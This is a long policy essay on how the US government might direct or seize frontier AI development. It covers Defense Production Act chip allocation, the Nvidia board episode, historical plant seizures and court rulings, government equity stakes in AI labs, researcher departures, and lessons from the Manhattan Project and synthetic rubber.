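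The buyer must still pay for goods ordered under a priority rating. The project's share for one quarter would cost most of the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all of the act's programmes in the 2027 fiscal year. Officials could avoid much of this expense by rating a private laboratory's own orders, which its investors would pay for.

Epoch AI's figures show the computing power of the chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 30 per cent cut would set deliveries to commercial cloud providers back by less than five months, and the machines already installed would keep running. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A cut would therefore raise prices and tighten usage limits, and it would do the most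 harm to laboratories outside the project that rent their computing power.

Allies lose only six units, but some of them could retaliate. South Korea buys accelerators and also makes most of the memory inside them, and its government could tell SK Hynix and Samsung to serve Korean customers first. Sparing the allies would raise the cut to American cloud companies from 30 to 37.5 per cent. That seems worthwhile for a government worried about its supply of memory, but the president would find it hard to justify the larger cut to companies such as Microsoft.

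An order limited to Nvidia would also affect American companies unevenly. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Broadcom supplies them. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. If officials left TPUs out of the order, Google would gain an advantage over every rival that depends on Nvidia.

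### Where wartime methods fit

An allocation board for accelerators would have an easier job than the War Production Board in some respects, because it would deal with one class of product and a handful of American sellers. The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

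Officials who need computing capacity quickly would do best to start with the machines those five companies already own. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a report by The Decoder, gives the world total in January 2026. Ten per cent of the five companies' share would have been about a million H100-equivalents, already installed and connected to power. The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so the government could probably obtain such capacity in weeks with a rated order for cloud time, if the machines were in the United States. A single large training run is harder to supply this way, because it needs many chips close together and joined by fast links.

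Chips are harder to measure than steel because they improve so fast. A tonne of plate was worth much the same from one quarter to the next, but the number of accelerators soon becomes a poor measure of their computing power. In one quarter, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent while the computing power shipped doubled. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) shows how quickly a new generation can take a large share of sales. A board that allotted chips by number would soon have every claimant demanding the newest ones, and would have to allot computing power instead.

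Rationing also requires records of where goods end up, and the export controls have not produced complete ones for chips. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### Contracts and the wait for new capacity

The act's protection against damages claims makes signed contracts a smaller legal obstacle than they appear. The financial problem is bigger. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion. Nvidia made those commitments expecting commercial sales. Smaller cloud companies have often borrowed to buy chips they expect to rent out, and the act does nothing for a borrower whose chips have gone to the government.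 A large diversion might therefore require loan guarantees for customers whose orders are delayed. Title III allows such guarantees, but Congress has not funded them on anything like this scale.

The wait for new capacity is worse. In 1942 carmakers could switch to making aircraft engines within months, because much of their machinery and most of their workers could be used for both. Nobody can turn a car plant into an advanced chip factory. The nearest equivalent to stopping car production would be to stop making phone and laptop processors, some of which come from the same TSMC production lines as AI chips. Washington could not order TSMC to do this in Taiwan, but it could press American customers such as Apple to give up capacity they have reserved. Packaging and memory would limit the gain, because phone processors use different forms of both.

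On a two-year timeline, new substrate plants, memory factories and turbines would be ready near the end or too late, so officials would have to work mostly with chips that private companies have already ordered. Acting earlier would help more, but leaders who doubt short timelines have little reason to pay for capacity years ahead, and private buyers have so far paid for much of it.

Small stocks can still matter in the first weeks. One system seller interviewed by Martin said most manufacturers quoted 12 to 16 weeks for a server, while Supermicro could ship certain models in two. Other sellers reported waits of up to a year. A buyer with a rating could take the ready machines at once, but the first few orders would use them up.

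### The intervention at Nvidia

In November 2026 the government influenced Nvidia without issuing an order. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal that raised security concerns, and the chairman publicly ruled out his return. Six days after the chairman's statement, the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Basu (2026) reports in *Nvidia's one-man board* that Trump joined the decisive board meeting by telephone and, according to one source, pushed harder for Huang's return than Huang did.

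*Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Trump telling CNBC, "I convinced them." Trump also said he had assured the board that, if it took Huang back, his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company at the time. At the December hearing, Huang said Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors.

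A week before that hearing, the Washington Post had reported that the Pentagon considered a more forceful approach. According to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), three people familiar with the matter told the Post that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed whether the threat of the Defense Production Act could give them leverage over the board. One unnamed official said the act could force Nvidia to move more production to military projects. A Defense Department official told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and the under-secretary, Emil Michael, had made no such proposal.

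The two accounts contradict each other, and both rely on anonymous sources. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February makes the Post's report easier to believe, but does not confirm it. Even the Post described a discussion among officials, not a threat made to Nvidia. The act would also have been an odd way to win an argument about personnel, since it gives the president power over production but, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out, no power over who runs a company.

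Trump's influence is much better documented than the Pentagon's discussion. It came from things only the government could offer, chiefly a statement that Huang was not a security risk and a promise of leniency. The administration had already used its control of export licences in a similar way, letting Nvidia sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and later a more powerful chip for 25 per cent. The government did not have to find that chips were scarce to do any of this, and courts had little to review. Senators of both parties asked which officials had advised the board and what they had said.

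The episode is weaker evidence that a president could make Nvidia act against its own interests. The board faced a falling share price, which Trump said helped his case, and the shares rose by nearly 31 per cent on the news. Diverting chips to a national project would be a different request, but Nvidia might not find it much harder to accept. It already has more orders than it can fill, so it would lose little by selling to the government at full price. The strongest resistance would probably come from the cloud companies and laboratories whose deliveries the government took.

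## Seizing companies or buying into them

The US government owned no shares in Nvidia when Trump pressed its board to take Jensen Huang back. Ownership would give officials a more formal means of control over a company, and they could get it in four ways: seizing the firm temporarily, nationalising it permanently, building a plant for a private firm to run, or holding a minority stake. Acquiring more property does not always give the state more control.

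| Form | Who owns the business | Who runs it | What the state can decide | American case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary seizure | Private owners, who later get it back | Usually the same managers, under federal orders | Almost anything within the law, for as long as the seizure lasts | Railways, 1917–20 |
| Permanent nationalisation | The state | Managers answerable to the state | Everything, including whether the business continues | Tennessee's main private power company, bought in 1939 |
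| Government-owned, contractor-operated | The state owns the plant, the firm keeps the rest of its business | The firm | What the plant makes and who receives it | Munitions plants, 1940–45 |
| Minority share | Mostly private investors | The company's own management | Whatever the shares' votes or a side agreement allow | Intel, 2025 |

### The railways under federal control

President Wilson took over the railways in the First World War after a system for prioritising freight broke down, much as the War Production Board's priority ratings did 25 years later. In 1917 federal agencies marked so many of their own shipments as urgent that about 85 per cent of the freight on one busy division of the Pennsylvania Railroad had priority. Loaded cars stood outside the eastern ports while shippers elsewhere were more than 100,000 cars short. Rivalry and antitrust law discouraged the railway companies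 from pooling their tracks. On 26 December Wilson announced that the government would take possession of the railways two days later, under a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime.

William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the railroads as one network. His Railroad Administration sent freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track, cut duplicate passenger trains and ordered 100,000 freight cars to standard designs. Most of the experienced managers stayed on. The shareholders kept their property, and in March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. McAdoo raised wages and then freight rates, the latter by about a quarter, but the increase did not cover the cost. The government had lost more than $1 billion by the time it returned the lines in March 1920.

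The railways suited this treatment because their problem was coordination, which a single manager could fix with the existing staff and track. The rent formula would work badly for AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A rent based on past profits would therefore pay its investors nothing, and they would ask a court for more.

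### Plant seizures in the Second World War

Roosevelt and Truman seized plants, companies or whole industries about 60 times during the Second World War, and the War Department handled nearly half of these seizures. Most began with a labour dispute in which workers had gone on strike or one side had refused an order from the War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes. A few had other causes. For example, the Navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster in April 1942 because it was badly run.

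In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to take over a North American Aviation plant near Los Angeles where workers were on strike. Work resumed within days, and the government returned the plant to the company in less than a month. Roosevelt relied mainly on his general powers as president, since Congress did not give him clear authority to seize plants over strikes until June 1943.

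In a typical seizure, an officer put up a notice, asked the managers to carry on and waited for the dispute to ease. This was enough because both sides wanted to make the product and disagreed only about pay or union membership.

Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, was much harder to seize because its chairman, Sewell Avery, would not cooperate. He refused to obey the War Labor Board's order to extend a union contract, and on 27 April 1944 two soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government left within weeks. Ward defied further orders, so in December the Army seized its properties in seven cities. A federal judge ruled that the seizure law covered production but not shops. An appeals court disagreed, and the Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide. During the seizure, Ward's executives kept control of enough of the business that the Army never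 fully ran it.

A laboratory that objected on principle would probably behave more like Ward than like the aircraft plant. Soldiers could occupy its offices, but most of its computing runs in other companies' data centres, and officials would need its engineers to show them how the training system works.

### Government plants run by private firms

Washington also avoided many conflicts over ownership by paying for new plants itself. In 1940 manufacturers did not want to pay for factories that might be useless after the war. That August the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which spent about $7 billion on some 2,300 projects. It paid for the land, buildings and machines, kept ownership, and leased each plant to a firm, which had usually designed it. The rent was often nominal if the government was the customer, and many leases gave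 the firm an option to buy. By the end of the war the corporation owned nearly all the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber and magnesium.

The Army had tighter control of its own ordnance plants, where it owned the explosives as well as the building and paid the contractor a fee. In both arrangements the firm supplied and retained its own engineers and methods.

For AI, the equivalent would be a public data centre that a laboratory runs under contract. Officials could decide which training runs to allow there and could refuse to renew the contract. The government would own the model only if the contract said so, and the laboratory would keep the knowledge of how to train the next one. The government would also own hardware that ages much faster than a wartime machine tool. Even so, this is the least disruptive way for a government to own something important in AI, because nobody has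 to sell a company or change employer.

### Truman's steel seizure and *Youngstown v. Sawyer*

During the Korean War the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages. A federal board recommended a rise, but the companies said they could pay it only by raising prices more than the government's price controllers would allow. Truman feared that a strike would stop the flow of munitions. On 8 April 1952, hours before the strike was due, he ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The company presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

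Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure. Two laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but its lawyers admitted that Truman had not met them. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Black held that the president's constitutional command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going. He concluded that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do.

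Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the act, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the act went against Congress's expressed or implied will. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because of the 1947 vote. As attorney general in 1941 he had defended the seizure of North American Aviation, so he had to explain why that case was different. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, listed earlier presidents who had acted first in an emergency and left Congress to respond. Truman had done the same, and Congress had taken no action.

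A president who seized an AI laboratory by decree would face the same analysis. A judge could read the lapse of the Defense Production Act's requisition powers as a refusal by Congress or merely as silence. A provision of the Selective Service law might avoid this problem. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles meant exclusively for the armed forces and take over the plant of a firm that refuses. No court has decided whether a model is an "article" or a laboratory is a "plant". The provision might help a government obtain a military version of a model, but not stop a public release.

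*Youngstown* protects companies less well when the property is easy to copy. The Court ruled eight weeks after the seizure, and the companies got their mills back largely unchanged. Officials who seized a laboratory's servers could copy the weights on the first day, and a later order to return the servers would not undo the copying.

### Compensation and the price of a laboratory

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for the private property it takes. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the clause does not otherwise limit what the government can take, which may include patents, copyrights and company shares. In the paper's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each. The government would pay $200 million for control of the company, or more if the shareholders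 persuaded a court that a buyer would normally have to pay a premium.

Courts usually award market value for a permanent taking and start with a fair rent for a temporary one, but the Supreme Court went further in two cases that followed the wartime seizures. In 1949 it ruled that the Army, which had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, had to pay for the customers the owner lost as well as for the use of the building. In 1951 it made the government pay a coal company $2,241 because a wage order had added to the company's losses while its mine was under federal control. Much of an AI laboratory's value, like the laundry's, lies in its customers, who could switch to a rival within days of a seizure, so even a short seizure could cost far more than rent.

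Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in its stock-market flotation, according to Porcaro. The table compares the cost of several purchases with the Defense Department's fiscal 2025 budget of about $850 billion.

| Purchase | Price | Share of the 2025 defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic, at its target valuation | $1.4 trillion | 165 per cent |
| All of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion | 100 per cent |
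| 5 per cent of Anthropic | $70 billion | 8 per cent |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | 5 per cent |
| The Intel stake, at cost | $8.9 billion | 1 per cent |

A buyer would also take on the company's debts and contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for the flotation disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. The price of a stake has also risen. In July Deutscher put a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic at $48.25 billion, about $22 billion less than the same stake would cost at the valuation the company was seeking by November.

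A government could still nationalise companies at these prices. When Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways in 1947 and 1948, it paid the owners in government bonds instead of cash. The state also gets an asset for its money, unlike when it pays soldiers' wages. The greater danger for taxpayers is that the government pays the market price and the company then loses much of its value because customers or researchers leave.

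### Intel and the proposals for stakes in laboratories

Minority shares have been much easier for Washington to get. In August 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded the company in grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Malay Mail (2026) carried a Reuters report that the holding was worth more than $50 billion eight months after the deal, and that Trump thought he "should have asked for more".

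By June 2026 the Trump administration held stakes of some kind in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites. One of the smallest, a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, may be the most powerful. Deutscher notes that it lets officials veto plant closures and certain other decisions, while the Intel stake carries no comparable veto. A golden share in an AI laboratory could similarly let officials veto the release of a model or the sale of its weights, at almost no cost to the Treasury. The laboratory would have to agree, though, and U.S. Steel agreed because it needed the government's approval for its merger with Nippon Steel.

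OpenAI started the discussion about government stakes in AI laboratories. Sam Altman had privately pitched the idea to officials well before Trump raised it publicly, and in April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund. On 5 June Trump told reporters that a government share in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be "a beautiful thing". That same morning, his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way.

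In early July OpenAI reportedly suggested giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. The talks were at an early stage, other developers might have had to do the same, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic, according to Stan. Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes, but he ruled out nationalising the laboratories.

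Nobody has explained how the government would acquire these shares. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) said in June that no legal mechanism existed. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had considered a fund to which it and other AI companies would donate shares.

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The criticism applies more to buying new shares, which would put public money into the company, than to accepting donated ones, although a donor might still expect favours in return.

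### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger transfer in a bill of 18 June 2026, which would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the equity of large AI companies, payable in shares. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets the threshold at $200 million in annual AI receipts and gives companies 90 days to comply. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from their AI business so that the public would own half of the AI business alone.

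American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, making 200 in total, rather than hand over 50 of its existing shares. An investor who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5. The company would have to do this for every class of share and for any shares it issued later, whatever its own rules said.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission's representatives on company boards would have to put worker welfare, public safety and the bill's other goals ahead of profit where these conflicted, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not pass one if all the private shareholders voted against it.

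Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion. Each year the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value, or about $350 billion, partly in direct payments that the office estimated would start at more than $1,000 a person. The office also said the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. That is only partly right, because the public would have paid nothing for its shares but would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

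The bill calls the levy an excise tax because Congress has to compensate owners for a taking but not for a tax. Opponents would argue that a tax payable only by handing over half the company is a taking under another name. They might also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Sanders has better arguments than a president acting alone, since the seizure in *Youngstown* was struck down because no statute authorised it, but no court has ruled on a federal tax of this kind. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

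### Why a share of Anthropic might carry few votes

Anthropic's filing shows how little control a minority shareholder could have. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, of which these four matter most for control:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | At most 49.9 per cent for the whole class |
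| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1 per cent on almost everything |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

Buying 5 per cent of the Class A shares would give the government about 2.5 per cent of the ordinary vote. Buying all of them would give it 49.9 per cent, but the founders would still outvote it whenever most of them agreed. If it accepted Class N shares, it would, like Amazon, have a claim on profits and practically no vote. According to the filing, Class A investors generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote.

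The Sanders bill may avoid this problem because it applies to every class of share. If Anthropic had to issue a second F share and a second T share, the commission would hold half of each class's votes. A court would first have to decide whether a share with no claim on profits counts as equity under the bill.

The same structure might allow a cheaper form of seizure. Congress could authorise the government to take only the F and T shares, which carry nearly all the control and none of the profits. Their owners would claim a large sum for the loss of control, but a court would have no dividend or market price to base it on. Class A shares could lose value even though the government had taken none of them. It is far from clear that judges would accept this, and a court that saw it as a way to avoid paying for a $1.4 trillion company might well order a much higher price.

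### The arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues for public ownership on grounds of fairness and control. He says AI companies trained their models on the writing and art of millions of people, who should share in the profits. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he also says the public must be able to slow AI down. He had already asked for equal representation on company boards in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

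The fairness argument supports a claim on profits, which the government could also get through taxation. Shares have one advantage over a tax on profits, which is that they gain value with the company even if it reports losses for years. Votes and board seats have other uses. A director sees internal plans that a regulator would see only by knowing to ask, and can vote on problems no legislator foresaw. A government director would have been useful when OpenAI did not know what its own models were doing, but would have found out no sooner than the company's managers did.

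Several critics argue that politics would replace competition. The R Street Institute objects to minority stakes as well as outright ownership, because either would lead officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. It prefers broad taxes and general regulation. American Action Forum expects suppliers to care more about their standing with the White House than about their products. It also warns that one owner with representatives on every board could lead rival laboratories to coordinate, although the bill forbids the commission to use its votes that way. Antitrust lawyers worry about such coordination, but people who want the laboratories to slow down together might consider it the plan's main benefit.

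The financial conflict of interest is a bigger problem for anyone who wants public ownership to make AI safer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would then gain from the company's growth. Under the Sanders plan, voters would gain directly through an annual payment to every household, and a commission that blocked a profitable model would cut that payment. Alaska's politicians have fought for years over the much smaller fund that pays residents from oil money.

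Ownership would also give more power to whoever runs the executive branch. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. They would have had more ways to punish the company if they had held votes on its board. The commission's bipartisan membership offers some protection against this, but Trump's version of the idea has no such body.

Sanders has since proposed a way to control AI without owning it. His September bill with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Licensing applies to every company, however its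 founders have arranged their shares, and gives the regulator no reason to want higher profits. Government shareholdings are therefore better suited to dividing the gains from AI than to deciding which models are released.

### Staff who can leave

A government that bought a laboratory would own its weights, contracts and equipment, but the researchers could resign. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former laboratory employee writing as jhallard, argues that this could defeat the purpose of a takeover. Much of the knowledge in a laboratory is not written down. Researchers rely on judgement about which experiments to trust and which settings to try, and a few people can determine whether a laboratory leads the field or falls behind. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and chose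 their employer partly for its mission.

In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Work slows as staff become cautious and stop staying late. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors then worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has lost its lead.

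The best evidence for the objection comes from OpenAI. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The threat worked partly because Microsoft had jobs and computing power ready for them. Loyalty was not their only motive, since many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through. Meta's experience suggests that some of the knowledge belongs to teams rather than individuals. According to jhallard, Meta hired leading researchers from rivals on pay worth tens of millions of dollars and still did not catch up with the top laboratories.

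The effect of the departures would depend on where the staff could go. If Washington seized only Anthropic, its researchers could join OpenAI or Google the next week. If it took over every leading laboratory, or directed most new chips to one project, people who left would have trouble finding enough computing power to do the same work. Researchers could still retire, move abroad or stay and work less hard, and the government could not compel them to produce good ideas.

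The strength of the objection also depends on the government's aim. Officials who wanted to use an existing model during a crisis would mainly need the weights and enough engineers to keep the model running, though jhallard expects a model to lose its place at the frontier within about three months. If officials wanted to stop development, they might welcome resignations, as long as the staff who left did not restart the work elsewhere. The objection is strongest when the government takes over one unwilling laboratory and expects it to stay ahead of its rivals.

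Paying shareholders in full could make it harder to keep staff. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, which would be worth roughly $20 billion at the target valuation. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but a buyout would still leave them with no financial reason to work for the state. Ordinary employees would swap shares that might rise in value for cash and perhaps a government salary. A contract to run a public data centre avoids much of this problem, because the researchers keep their employer and their shares.

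jhallard also gives a reason to expect the objection to weaken. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research, and a company that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated process is easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A patient government could wait for that to happen before it took over. But a government that expects superintelligence within a year or two will be reluctant to wait, and automated research is one of the developments most likely to frighten it into acting.

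## How past crash research programmes unfolded

A government unwilling to wait for automated research could try to speed up development by spending more, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. American politicians who want a crash programme for AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, but it is a biased choice of precedent because few people propose repeating a project that failed.

### Who ran the Manhattan Project

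President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in June 1942, but the project moved slowly that summer. The Army engineer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. Nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the soldiers and the civilian research office under Vannevar Bush. On 17 September the Army put another engineer, Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Groves moved to buy the site within two days, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Energy Department's official history. He answered to a Military Policy Committee, chaired by Bush, with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and the research office.

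The government owned the Manhattan Project's main plants, and private firms built and ran them. DuPont took on the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar. It also gave up any patents from the work and promised to leave the bomb business after the war, because it had been accused of profiteering in the First World War. Tennessee Eastman ran one of the uranium plants, with equipment from General Electric and Westinghouse. These companies knew how to scale up a laboratory process for factory production, which most of the physicists did not. The Chicago scientists who had developed the reactor resented the arrangement and complained that their laboratory was becoming a subsidiary of DuPont.

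### Several routes at once

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which only a reactor could produce in quantity. In May 1942 Bush's advisers compared three ways of separating uranium-235 with the reactor route to plutonium. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the Military Policy Committee dropped one, the centrifuge, because its parts kept breaking, and moved the other three to full-scale construction without pilot plants.

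DuPont had warned that even in the best case it could not mass-produce plutonium before 1945, and that it thought the chances of doing so were low. On 1 December Groves told it to start anyway, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first showed that a reactor would work by achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction. Later that month Bush reported in *Present Status and Future Program* that both the possibilities and the difficulties had become clearer. Roosevelt committed about $500 million on 28 December.

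The project's decision to skip pilot plants led to breakdowns. At the electromagnetic plant, which used huge magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. Groves shut down the first production line in December 1943, and the first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Meanwhile, builders were putting up the half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant, although nobody could yet make the finely perforated barrier it depended on.

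In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told Groves about thermal diffusion, a method the Navy had been developing separately. Bush's office had rejected it in 1942 as too slow. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant more than twenty times the size of the Navy's.

The Manhattan Project's three uranium plants ended up working in series. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion took it further and electromagnetic separation completed the enrichment. No single method could have produced enough uranium-235 for a bomb by the summer of 1945, although the planners had expected one to prove best. Los Alamos also needed a second option when its first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in mid-1944. The laboratory switched to implosion, which a small group there had been studying since 1943.

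### Money, workers and priority ratings

Planners first expected the Manhattan Project to cost about $148 million between 1942 and 1944. It had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, according to Stine's study for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). About 80 per cent of the money went to producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, as Wellerstein shows in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). He argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one.

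Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the project's peak workforce at 125,310 employees in mid-1944. At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos and related sites. About 20 per cent of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, left every month. Wellerstein estimates that the project needed roughly half a million people to keep its posts filled until August 1945. It survived this turnover because it could train new welders far more easily than an AI laboratory can replace senior researchers.

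Groves also needed scarce materials while priority ratings were losing their value. According to *Groves takes command*, a history from Los Alamos, the head of the War Production Board refused him the highest rating, then gave way when Groves threatened to tell Roosevelt that the project would have to stop for lack of support. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, Bush's deputy, later called this rating a turning point.

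The Manhattan Project used the top priority rating, AAA, for only some of its purchases. According to the Manhattan District's internal history of the priorities programme (1947), officials kept the project's general rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The general rating began at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But from 26 September 1942, the project's own officers could assign an AAA rating to any order they could not otherwise fill in time. They used AAA ratings selectively, which kept them effective, and also looked for substitute materials. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

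The Manhattan Project's Tennessee site used about 0.9 per cent of the electricity produced in the United States, according to records that Cameron Reed collected and Wellerstein cites. This is far less than the commonly claimed figure of a seventh, which Gosling repeats.

### Secrecy and the spies

Groves divided the Manhattan Project's work into compartments, so that people knew only what their own job required. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Most of Congress knew nothing about the project either, though in February 1944 a few of its leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for it. Secrecy irritated the scientists, but it spared Groves the hearings and local lobbying that usually slow a large public project.

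Secrecy kept the Manhattan Project hidden from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence heard of British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan District existed. At Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed on information about the bomb's design, and none knew about the others. The US Energy Department's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* says most of the spies were volunteers who acted from conviction, not for money. It estimates that they brought forward the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945.

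The Manhattan Project's security officers believed that prompt action had stopped any "substantial amount" of information from getting out, according to a wartime page of the project's history quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the public did not learn of a fourth Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, until 2019. The FBI had known since 1955 that he had defected, according to the CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers*.

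Compartmentalisation limited what one spy could take, but Fuchs worked in the theoretical division, where much of the information came together. The model's weights would be a similar weak point in a frontier AI project. A thief who copied them would have a finished product, whereas Soviet engineers still had to build reactors. Success also shows rivals that the technology is possible. A CIA study of why American analysts misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb mentions the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

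### Synthetic rubber

The rubber programme began with much less scientific uncertainty. German chemists had developed a usable synthetic rubber, Buna S, before the war. American oil and rubber companies knew the process but had made little Buna S because natural rubber was cheaper.

The federal government caused the delay. In May 1941 it contracted for plants that could make only 40,000 long tons of synthetic rubber a year. Time's 1942 article *The Die Is Cast* said officials had done practically nothing effective for five months after Pearl Harbor, and called this the worst scandal of the war effort. Planned capacity did rise to 805,000 tons a year by mid-1942, according to Hucks (1947), an official in the rubber programme.

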